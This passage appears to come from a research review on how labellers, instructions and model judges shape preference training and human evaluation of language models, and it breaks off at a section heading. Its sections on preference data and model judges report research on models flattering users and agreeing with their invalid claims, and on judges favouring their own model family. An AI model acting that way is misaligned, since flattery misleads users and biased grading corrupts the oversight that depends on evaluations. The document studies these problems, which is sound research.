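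Agreeing with a user is often right, for instance when the user's claim is true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether each claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They studied three sets of human choices, made by crowdworkers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, by visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena, and by annotators from five countries for Community Alignment, a project on differences in values.

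| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, both answers most often agreed to the same degree. The positive gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but Chatbot Arena is a clear exception in the last column. The differences between the datasets are evidence against a general human preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result also depends on the judges, the examples they see and their task.

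There is also evidence that most sycophancy arises before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training, using three tests (*Don't Blame The Preferences*). In every case, the model trained only on demonstrations already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, and some forms increased during that stage.

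These results are compatible with the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe, because the average may hardly change if preference training increases agreement on some prompts and reduces it on others. Yang and colleagues' models also learned from preferences through direct preference optimisation or a related method, so the study does not show how much more sycophantic reinforcement learning with a reward model would have made them. On the current evidence, labellers' choices can strengthen sycophancy, but correcting only the preference labels would probably leave much of it in place.

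### Error and difference of opinion

Labellers also disagree with one another, and it matters why. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer "Seven minutes" as the answer to the question about boiling an egg, and 40% prefer the answer that gives a time for each kind of yolk. The split could be random error, if all of them would prefer the short answer on reflection but often click the wrong one in a hurry. It could also be a real difference of opinion, with some people wanting a quick answer and others wanting the options.

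A reward model trained on these labels learns the same score gap, about 0.41, whether the minority votes were slips or opinions. If the supervised model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, reinforcement learning that reached its optimum would produce the short answer about 98% of the time. This is good if the minority votes were slips, but if they were opinions, the model now gives 40% of people an answer they like less. A model trained on demonstrations from the same labellers would have kept roughly their 60/40 split.

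More labels reduce the effect of random error. If labellers all prefer the same answer but mistakenly pick the other one a quarter of the time, the preferred answer still wins 75% of comparisons, and a larger sample makes the order clearer. But more labels don't correct a shared bias, because the labellers' errors all go in the same direction. A labeller who holds the same misconception as the user will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this happens most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they haven't tested this.

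To tell error from opinion, a developer can give the same labeller the same pair of outputs twice. Labellers who made a mistake will often change their answer, while those with a settled preference should repeat it. Low agreement between labellers doesn't by itself show that their opinions differ. Agreement between Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, corrected for chance, was 0.94 when they marked refusals but only 0.64 when they marked factual errors. Whether a statement is true isn't a matter of taste, so the lower figure more likely reflects how hard facts are to check.

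### When a model supplies the labels

A language model can compare outputs far more cheaply than a person can. Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 per thousand for human comparisons on 10,000 prompts, while model-made comparisons cost $6 per thousand. GPT-4 agreed with the human labellers 65% of the time. Its judgements were more consistent than theirs, however, and training on them gave different results from training on human labels, especially when the researchers optimised hard for the reward model's score. They got closer to human labels by combining 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, and reversing a quarter of the choices at random. These simulated labels then ranked training methods in almost the same order as human labels did (a correlation of 0.98).

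Developers soon began combining human and model judgements. For the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic used human judgements of helpfulness and a model's judgements of harmlessness. Developers can also leave out comparisons and have a model grade each output against a written rubric during training.

Model-made labels contain less random error, but they can share a strong bias, because they may all come from the same model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges picked the more flattering of two answers about 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Written principles don't necessarily remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model labelled answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

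The wording of a rubric can also encourage inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with versions whose rubrics played these values down. Emphasising the values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

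Human preference labels are still needed to check model-made ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues found the flattery bias in model judges because they had paid people to judge the same pairs. Before using a model to grade more than 40,000 examples, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared its judgements with human labels on 398 others and found about 92% agreement. People are also the only direct source of information about what they want. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for this reason, since a model judge could at best have estimated how their answers would differ.

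## What are human evaluators measuring after finetuning?

Human evaluators measure how often a particular group of people, given particular instructions and prompts, prefers one model's outputs to another's. They may use the same interface as the labellers who rank outputs for a reward model, but researchers prepare the comparisons differently because someone will use the result to make a decision, such as whether to release a model.

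For training, a developer can pick whatever comparisons improve the reward model most, such as pairs of outputs that are close in quality. Evaluation prompts should instead resemble the requests the model will receive in use. They should also be absent from the training data, since a model may do well on a prompt it was trained on and badly on similar ones.

An evaluation also compares finished models, sometimes from rival developers. Researchers hide which model wrote which output so that evaluators can't favour a model because of its name. They also randomise the order of the outputs so that, if evaluators tend to pick the first one, each model benefits about equally often.

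Even new test prompts can favour one model. OpenAI's main test prompts came from customers who had written them for early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results changed little when OpenAI repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

### Baselines, flags and public votes

In the simplest design, evaluators compare every model with the same baseline. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, because it performed near the middle of the group. Against a much weaker baseline, every good model would win nearly all its comparisons, so their win rates would hardly differ.

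The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns reward model scores into probabilities, can also estimate how often one model would beat another from their win rates against the same baseline. If one model beats the baseline 70% of the time and another beats it 60% of the time, their odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 14 to 9, so the first model should win about 61% of direct comparisons. The estimate can be wrong if the models are good at different things.

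A win rate also doesn't identify what was wrong with the losing output, but the labellers' yes-or-no answers can help. These answers showed that InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 and more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. Most of the other faults, including violent content and harmful advice, were too rare for a reliable comparison. If 1% of a model's outputs contain violent content, 400 outputs will include about four violent ones. A model with half the rate will produce about two, and chance alone often causes a difference of that size.

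On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees outputs from two unnamed models and votes for one. The voter knows what the prompt meant, which a hired labeller has to guess. However, visitors decide for themselves whether to take part and what to ask, and they don't have to check facts. Developers can also train on such votes, which makes later votes harder to interpret.

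Researchers often turn votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the standard scale, a model with a lead of d points should win this share of its comparisons:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%.

### Sampling error

Suppose that evaluators prefer model A to model B in 60% of 400 comparisons. Another 400 prompts would give a slightly different figure. If the comparisons are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

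margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 points either way. An interval calculated like this will contain the long-run win rate in about 95% of evaluations. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

Comparisons are often not independent. If four people judge each of 100 prompts, one unusual prompt can affect four of the 400 judgements. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgements, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per prompt and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same prompt. With m at 4 and ρ at 0.5, the 400 judgements carry as much information as 160 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to nearly 8 points. For the same money, 400 prompts with one judgement each would give a more precise win rate.

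### Rater error and shared bias

Raters also make mistakes. Suppose that one output in each pair really is better, that ties aren't allowed, and that each rater independently picks the better output 84% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

This is close to the agreement between the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data. If model A is really better on 70% of prompts, such raters will choose it when they are right about those prompts and when they are wrong about the rest:

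0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.16 ≈ 0.64

Raters' random mistakes make the models look more alike than they are, but they don't change which one is ahead. Collecting more prompts makes the estimate more precise, but it still converges on 64% rather than the true value. Counting several raters' votes separately has the same problem, because each vote is still right only 84% of the time. Having several raters judge each pair and counting only the majority's choice reduces the error.

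This works only if the raters make different mistakes. The last column of the table covers pairs where the worse output misleads people, for example by sounding more confident, so each rater has only a 30% chance of picking the better one.

| Raters per pair | Majority is right, ordinary pairs | A true 70% appears as | Majority is right, misleading pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 84% | 64% | 30% |
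| 3 | 93% | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 97% | 69% | 16% |

Adding raters makes the verdict worse on pairs where a bias shared by the raters misleads them. Using different people, such as held-out labellers who produced none of the training data, helps only if they don't have the same bias.

The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that every pair is equally hard. If raters were right 84% of the time on every pair, no model could score above 84%, even if all its outputs were better. Yet InstructGPT scored 85% against GPT-3. The one-point difference is within the margin of error, but a likelier explanation is that labellers make fewer mistakes when the outputs differ a lot.

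### Blind grading by professionals

For specialised work, researchers need evaluators who know the job. To build *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, with an average of 14 years' experience. They wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times.

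OpenAI then hired more professionals from the same occupations to grade 220 of the tasks. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their rankings in writing. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with the human's work.

Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The margin of error on 47.6% would be about 2 points if all the comparisons were independent, and nearly 7 points if the nine judgements on each task always agreed. The real margin lies between the two. Results for single occupations are much less certain because each rests on five tasks.

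Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement between the graders, who were experienced professionals, averaged 70.8%. Two graders who guessed at random would average 50% if they never used ties, and 56% if they used them a third of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that graders often considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness, so some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which fits the idea that people make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large.

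A second group of experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work to be better after all. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. These differences matter to someone deciding whether to use a model, but the win rate counts every case equally as a loss.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a model's work could have judged it more harshly or more kindly.

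Presentation also affected the results. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting mistakes, and prompting it to check its work and layout thoroughly raised its win rate by 5 points. The tasks were easier than real jobs in one respect, since the prompt contained all the context the model needed. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to less than half their length and left it to work out the missing context.

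OpenAI's later announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.5*, reports much higher rates of wins or ties: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rise is far too large to be sampling error, but it measures progress accurately only if comparable graders judged the old and new models. The human baseline is also becoming too weak to separate the best models at these rates. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested using stronger models' work as the baseline instead.

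Elo ratings avoid the problem by comparing models with one another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, adapted the GDPval tasks and rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the standard scale, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. It also took far fewer steps per task. The results tables in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cover about 40 tests but not GDPval. Developers choose which evaluations to publish, so a model's published results may not be typical of its performance.

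### What published evaluations leave out

To interpret an evaluation, a reader needs to know who judged what and under which instructions. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers report this. They used language models to search 9,172 papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 1,891 in which people had evaluated long generated text. They sampled 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, confirmed that 284 were relevant, and coded those by hand. The figures below come from these 284 papers.

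| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---:|
| Qualities judged | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of evaluators | 77% |
| Instructions to evaluators | about 50% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 46% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for. They gave credit for even a brief mention of a detail, so the table probably overstates how much the papers reported. On a set of papers used to train the coders, the coders matched the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, and most papers after that had a single coder. Coding error therefore makes a figure like 46% approximate, but it can hardly explain why so few papers report any statistics.

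Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was 3 evaluators and 170 items. The missing sample-size calculation, called a power analysis, shows whether that is enough. Suppose one model really wins 60% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of a result statistically different from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 195 independent comparisons. If the model wins 55%, they need about 780.

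These numbers assume perfect raters. If raters are right 84% of the time, a true 60% appears as 57%, and the number needed rises from 195 to about 420. Most of the 284 papers used formats other than pairwise comparison, so the figures don't apply to them directly. Still, a typical paper with 170 items could easily miss a real difference between two models, or find one and overstate its size.

### Checking a model judge against people

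Careful human evaluation is slow. Grading one GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, so grading 1,980 comparisons for each model would take about 2,000 hours. Researchers increasingly use model judges instead. In Mei and colleagues' counts, the share of EMNLP conference papers on long text that used human evaluation fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. Half of the hand-coded papers used both model judges and people.

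To validate a model judge, researchers have it judge items that people have also judged, then compare how often it agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, a model checks each answer against a rubric that experts wrote, as in OpenAI's medical test HealthBench. The judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. GDPval's experimental automated grader agreed with people less often (65.7%) than people agreed with one another (70.8%).

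Agreement between people is the natural standard for a judge, but a judge can exceed it. If each person picks the better output 84% of the time, two people will agree on 73% of pairs, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 84%. A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as accurate as one person, provided its mistakes are independent of theirs.

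Model judges' mistakes are often correlated. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 annotators compared 2,205 pairs of outputs in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better output or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve models then judged the same pairs.

The most accurate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human choice 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common human answer would have scored 66.0%, mainly because annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties. After correction for chance, the five best judges agreed with one another more (0.46) than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. Each judge was wrong about 38% of the time, so all five would have been wrong on less than 1% of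 comparisons if their errors had been independent. A majority vote among them was no better than the best single judge.

Some of these apparent errors may have been the annotator's. Only one person annotated each pair, and a colleague or the team's lead reviewed the work, but nobody labelled the pair again independently. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore can't measure how far people agreed on these pairs, or how close the judges came to the human standard. A second human opinion would be useful where all five models' judgments differed from the annotator's.

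Readers can't tell from the judges' written rationales which verdicts are wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people 390 of these rationales, without the outputs, and asked which output each one favoured. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers could identify its verdict from 87% of the rationales, and only 2% pointed to the output that the annotator had preferred. Because the judges argued consistently for the wrong answer, a developer who reads only the rationales may find them convincing.

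Validation can reveal some biases. When the researchers swapped the order of the outputs, the judges gave the same verdict only 64.8% of the time on average, though the two most consistent did so about 87% of the time. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer output more often than people did. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model by 5 to 11 points. GDPval's GPT-5-based grader likewise agreed less well with people about strong OpenAI models. A developer can correct for order by running each comparison in both orders, but should use a judge from another family if its own model is in the test.

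An overall agreement rate can hide such biases. Suppose experts compare models A and B 1,000 times and prefer each 500 times, and a judge agrees with the experts on 800 of the comparisons. If the 200 disagreements favour each model equally, the judge also reports a tie. If they all favour A, the judge reports that A wins 70% of the time. Agreement is 80% in both cases, so researchers need to check which model the disagreements favour, as well as how many there are.

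A validation result also applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of material tested. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of the judging prompt on 35 combinations of language and criterion. The same judge came first under all three versions in only 4 of the 35 combinations. A judge validated on earlier models may do worse on stronger ones, whose mistakes are harder to see.

Comparing a model judge with people can't reveal mistakes that both make. If a confident but false answer misleads both the annotator and the judge, their agreement counts as a success in the validation. Finding these errors takes an independent check, such as testing the code or looking up the fact.

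## How does the choice of labellers affect the result?

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they hired labellers. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic looked for people who wrote well.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that was sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. They gave candidates for the InstructGPT project four tests:

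- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt. The researchers compared these rankings with their own too.
- Candidates wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts that needed a careful answer, and the researchers rated them from 1 to 7.
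- Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice. For rankings, 75% was fairly high, since it was slightly above the rate at which researchers agreed with each other on the earlier summarisation project.

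OpenAI said it couldn't legally hire labellers by demographic group, so it used the fourth test as a substitute. This was the only test in which candidates could get credit for knowing something the researchers might not, and it relied on what candidates reported about themselves.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 labellers answered a voluntary survey. About 74% were under 35 and 89% had a degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Each respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points, and the labellers who didn't reply may have differed from those who did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the team didn't represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time.

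*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project that began with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who held the site's "master" qualification. The workers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read the workers' conversations and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. The researchers didn't filter workers on agreement, and mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

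When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. If labellers chose between two options without ties, the agreement corrected for chance is 0.26. The reward model also did worse on this sample than on the rest of the test data, so the sample may have been unusually hard.

Even so, the reward model trained on these workers' choices picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with an average of 75% that another research group had reported for people. The labels were therefore useful despite the low agreement, probably because many of the workers' mistakes cancelled out.

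The reward model was confidently wrong on three items in that test, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The workers may have preferred such answers too. But people had written at least the worst of these answers, and the reward model had trained only on text from models, so it may also have erred because the material was unfamiliar.

### What agreement proves

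OpenAI's screening didn't produce a team with unusually high agreement. The screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while the held-out labellers, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce.

The unscreened labellers may have been more accurate, but they could also have agreed more because they relied on the same shortcut. Take the earlier hypothetical group whose members are each right 84% of the time, make independent mistakes and so agree on 73% of pairs. Labellers in a second group are just as accurate on 85% of pairs, but on the other 15% they all choose the longer output, which is better only half the time. Their figures are

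agreement = 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.73 ≈ 0.77

accuracy = 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.84 ≈ 0.79

The second group agrees more often than the first but is right less often. These numbers match OpenAI's two agreement rates, so the rates alone don't show which of its groups judged better.

Agreement with researchers has a similar limit. A candidate who passes a 75% agreement cutoff makes much the same judgements as the researchers, including some of their mistakes. And when the choice between two outputs is a matter of taste, it isn't clear that the labeller should agree with anyone. Whether 63% agreement is a failure depends on what the developer hired labellers to do.

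### Three accounts of what a labeller is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for labellers. In the first, called extension, labellers apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. If a labeller disagrees with the designers, the designers can overrule the label.

In the second case, labellers provide evidence. They may know something the designers don't, such as whether a drug dose is safe or what a community finds offensive. Designers who disagree with such a label have a reason to reconsider their own view.

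In the third, labellers have authority, meaning that the designers should follow the labellers' decision because of whom the labellers represent, even if the designers think it is wrong. Coyne doubts that a single labeller could have this authority. A random or representative group might, if the developer also consents to it.

Each role calls for a different way of choosing labellers, checking their work and combining their answers. Coyne's recommendations are roughly as follows.

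| Labellers' role | Whom to choose | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Compare them with the designers' labels or with each other | Usually take one answer and treat dissent as error |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement is a useful sign | Usually take one answer, such as the majority's |
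| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Avoid both designers' labels and agreement | Keep the share of people who gave each answer |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Avoid both designers' labels and agreement | Use a fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

Agreement between labellers is a sensible check only if the question has a single answer. People with different opinions should disagree, and removing dissenters would distort a survey of public opinion. Majority voting can correct factual mistakes, but if 60% of a community dislikes an output, the vote records only that the community dislikes it and leaves out the views of the other 40%.

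Suppose 100 people judge whether a joke about a minority is offensive. Ten belong to the minority, and nine of them say yes. Of the other 90, 18 say yes, so the total is 27%. If labellers extend the designers' judgement, the designers' own opinion decides the answer. If the labels are evidence about what the whole community thinks, the result is 27%. If they are evidence about whether the joke hurts the minority, the minority's 90% is more informative, because its members are better placed to know. If the panel has the authority to decide, simple majority rule allows the joke, and giving the minority more weight needs its own justification. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra weight may be appropriate when a text disproportionately affects a minority.

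The same 100 labels can therefore support opposite training decisions. A developer needs to decide on the labellers' role before collecting labels, because the role also determines who should be on the panel.

### Which roles conflict

Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension inconsistent. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates his point. Suppose a developer recruits a representative panel in which 70% of members agree with the designers on 80% of items and the other 30% agree with them on 65%. The developer gives everyone a 40-item test and keeps those who match the designers on at least 30 items. If the items are independent, about 84% of the larger group and 12% of the smaller group pass. The smaller group's share of the panel falls from 30% to about 6%, so the panel no longer represents the public.

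According to Coyne, extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because labellers can't follow both the designers' opinion and an independent standard when the two differ. He makes an exception for designers who want the labels to follow the facts or a community's views, and says they should choose labellers who know about them.

His first example of a conflict is InstructGPT. He classes it as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". He then criticises OpenAI for also testing candidate labellers on sensitive speech and asking which groups they knew about, since these steps suggest that OpenAI wanted evidence.

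This criticism is only partly convincing. OpenAI marked the sensitive-speech test against its researchers' labels, as extension requires. It did look for independent knowledge with the question about cultural groups, but that fits Coyne's exception, since the researchers wanted labellers who were sensitive to different groups' preferences. The first and fourth tests are still in tension, because a candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks on the first for knowledge that candidates were asked about in the fourth.

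Coyne's second example is weaker. He reads Anthropic's project as mainly seeking evidence, and argues that its researchers diluted the workers' judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. But when describing how they recruited workers, Bai and colleagues say they used Slack to check that pay was fair and hear about problems. Those conversations may not have influenced the labels. OpenAI's researchers did answer questions about borderline cases in a chat room, but this suits a project meant to extend their own judgement.

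Authority and evidence are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly chosen.

Coyne recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities. Designers could decide on tone themselves, consult knowledgeable people about medical doses, survey a community about offensiveness, and let a representative panel decide how a model should handle political controversy. This is a sensible way to avoid conflicting requirements, but developers would still have to decide how much each quality should count. Coyne's argument is also conceptual, and he calls for experiments on how such choices affect labellers' judgements.

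### Whether different people give different labels

Another argument for diversity doesn't depend on representation. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people in different social positions notice different errors. Their example is primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy concentrated on male animals until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females. They conclude that individual labellers needn't be balanced, because several distinct perspectives can together produce a balanced result.

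This is plausible for a group that discusses a question, but labellers usually work alone. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent two opposing views of the same answer. A diverse group of labellers is therefore more useful if the developer also preserves or examines their disagreements.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data that can be used to test how much people's preferences differ. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

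The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than in the overall ranking. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model of the same size rose seven places in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot.

People in different places may also ask about different things, and a model can be better at some topics than others. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but poorly when participants could ask about anything. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for groups of people who had asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Individual preferences still differed when the question was the same.

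The researchers then simulated giving different groups the power to choose a model for everyone. They drew samples of people, found the model each sample rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited others. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the US, samples of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the population than representative samples of 100. Samples of 100 white people appeared to make better choices for the population as a whole than representative samples did, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

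No choice of labellers came close to pleasing everyone. US participants who compared the most popular model with others rated it highest only 45% of the time, though random choice among four models would give 25%. But OpenAI's held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as its training labellers did. These results are compatible because people with different values can still recognise a large improvement in following instructions. The choice of labellers probably matters more when models are closely matched or prompts are controversial.

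PRISM covers a wider range of people than most preference datasets, but all its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The answers they rated were limited to about 50 words, so the dataset provides little evidence about preferences for long or technical ones.

For technical answers, a labeller's expertise is likely to matter more than their nationality. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught. Bai and colleagues report that data from general and international Mechanical Turk workers was considerably worse than data from their US group, but they judged this by spot checks rather than a systematic study. The US workers also held a special qualification, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of country from that of experience.

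### Whether different labels change the model

Differences between labellers don't always affect the trained model. Random mistakes can cancel out, and a small group's preferences can be outweighed in a large pool. But reinforcement learning can magnify a small difference. In the earlier example, labellers who preferred one of two answers in 55% of comparisons produced a model that gave it 88% of the time. If another group preferred that answer in 45% of comparisons, a model trained on their choices would give it 12% of the time. If the developer pooled equal numbers of labels from both groups, training wouldn't change the model.

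Kirk and colleagues' simulation only chose among existing models, so it can't test how training on different groups' feedback changes a model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports the results of finetuning models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's feedback were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's measure (p = 0.002). The effect was consistent across seven model architectures, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

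Training seemed to change only the quality that the labellers had judged. Training on women's feedback about toxicity, for instance, didn't significantly change a model's emotional awareness. The paper concludes that group preferences enter the model without unintended changes to unrelated behaviour. This goes further than the evidence, because the researchers tested only two qualities, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove there was no effect. The experiment does show that the choice of labellers can change a trained model, but not that every difference between groups will.

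Few public preference datasets record labellers' backgrounds in enough detail to study how the choice of labellers affects the result. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which investigates training on the preferences of panels chosen by lottery, cites this as an obstacle to representative labelling. Its experiments use the PRISM dataset.

A developer without a diverse panel might ask a model judge to answer as a member of a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this with judges that rated offensiveness, intimacy and politeness. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt tended to push all of a judge's ratings in the same direction, whichever group the profile described. On politeness, this often brought the ratings closer to the group's, because the judges' ratings had started too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people. Yet only 5 of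 the 11 profiles moved the judge's ratings towards the side of the human average where the real group's ratings lay, about what chance would produce. On offensiveness, the profiles that raised a judge's ratings most also reduced its match with the group most. An apparent improvement can therefore come from correcting the judge's general bias, without any knowledge of the group.

### Professionals and working conditions

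Developers increasingly need labellers who can judge specialised work. In Coyne's terms, professionals like those who graded GDPval supply evidence about facts and professional standards, so a developer should choose them for what they know rather than how often they agree with its staff.

A qualified person can still produce poor labels if the job leaves no time to check an answer. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. Payment by the task rewards speed, and labellers earn less per hour when a task takes longer than expected. When Anthropic's workers pointed out that one type of model responded slowly, the company raised their pay for working with it.

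In OpenAI's survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair, and 6 found the work repetitive. The respondents had passed the screening and chosen to reply, so their answers don't describe labelling in general.

Press reports describe companies that recruit professionals through automated interviews and then set strict time limits on their work, both of which could affect the labels. An automated interview may favour people who speak fluently over those who judge carefully, and a lawyer with ten minutes to compare two contracts may have to judge them by their layout. But these reports don't measure any effect on the trained model. A developer could test the effect of time limits by randomly assigning equally qualified labellers to different limits, training a model on each set of labels, and having independent experts compare the results.

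## How do instructions and criteria affect the result?

Equally qualified labellers can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders if a developer gives them different instructions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told their labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

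### Why OpenAI reversed its priorities

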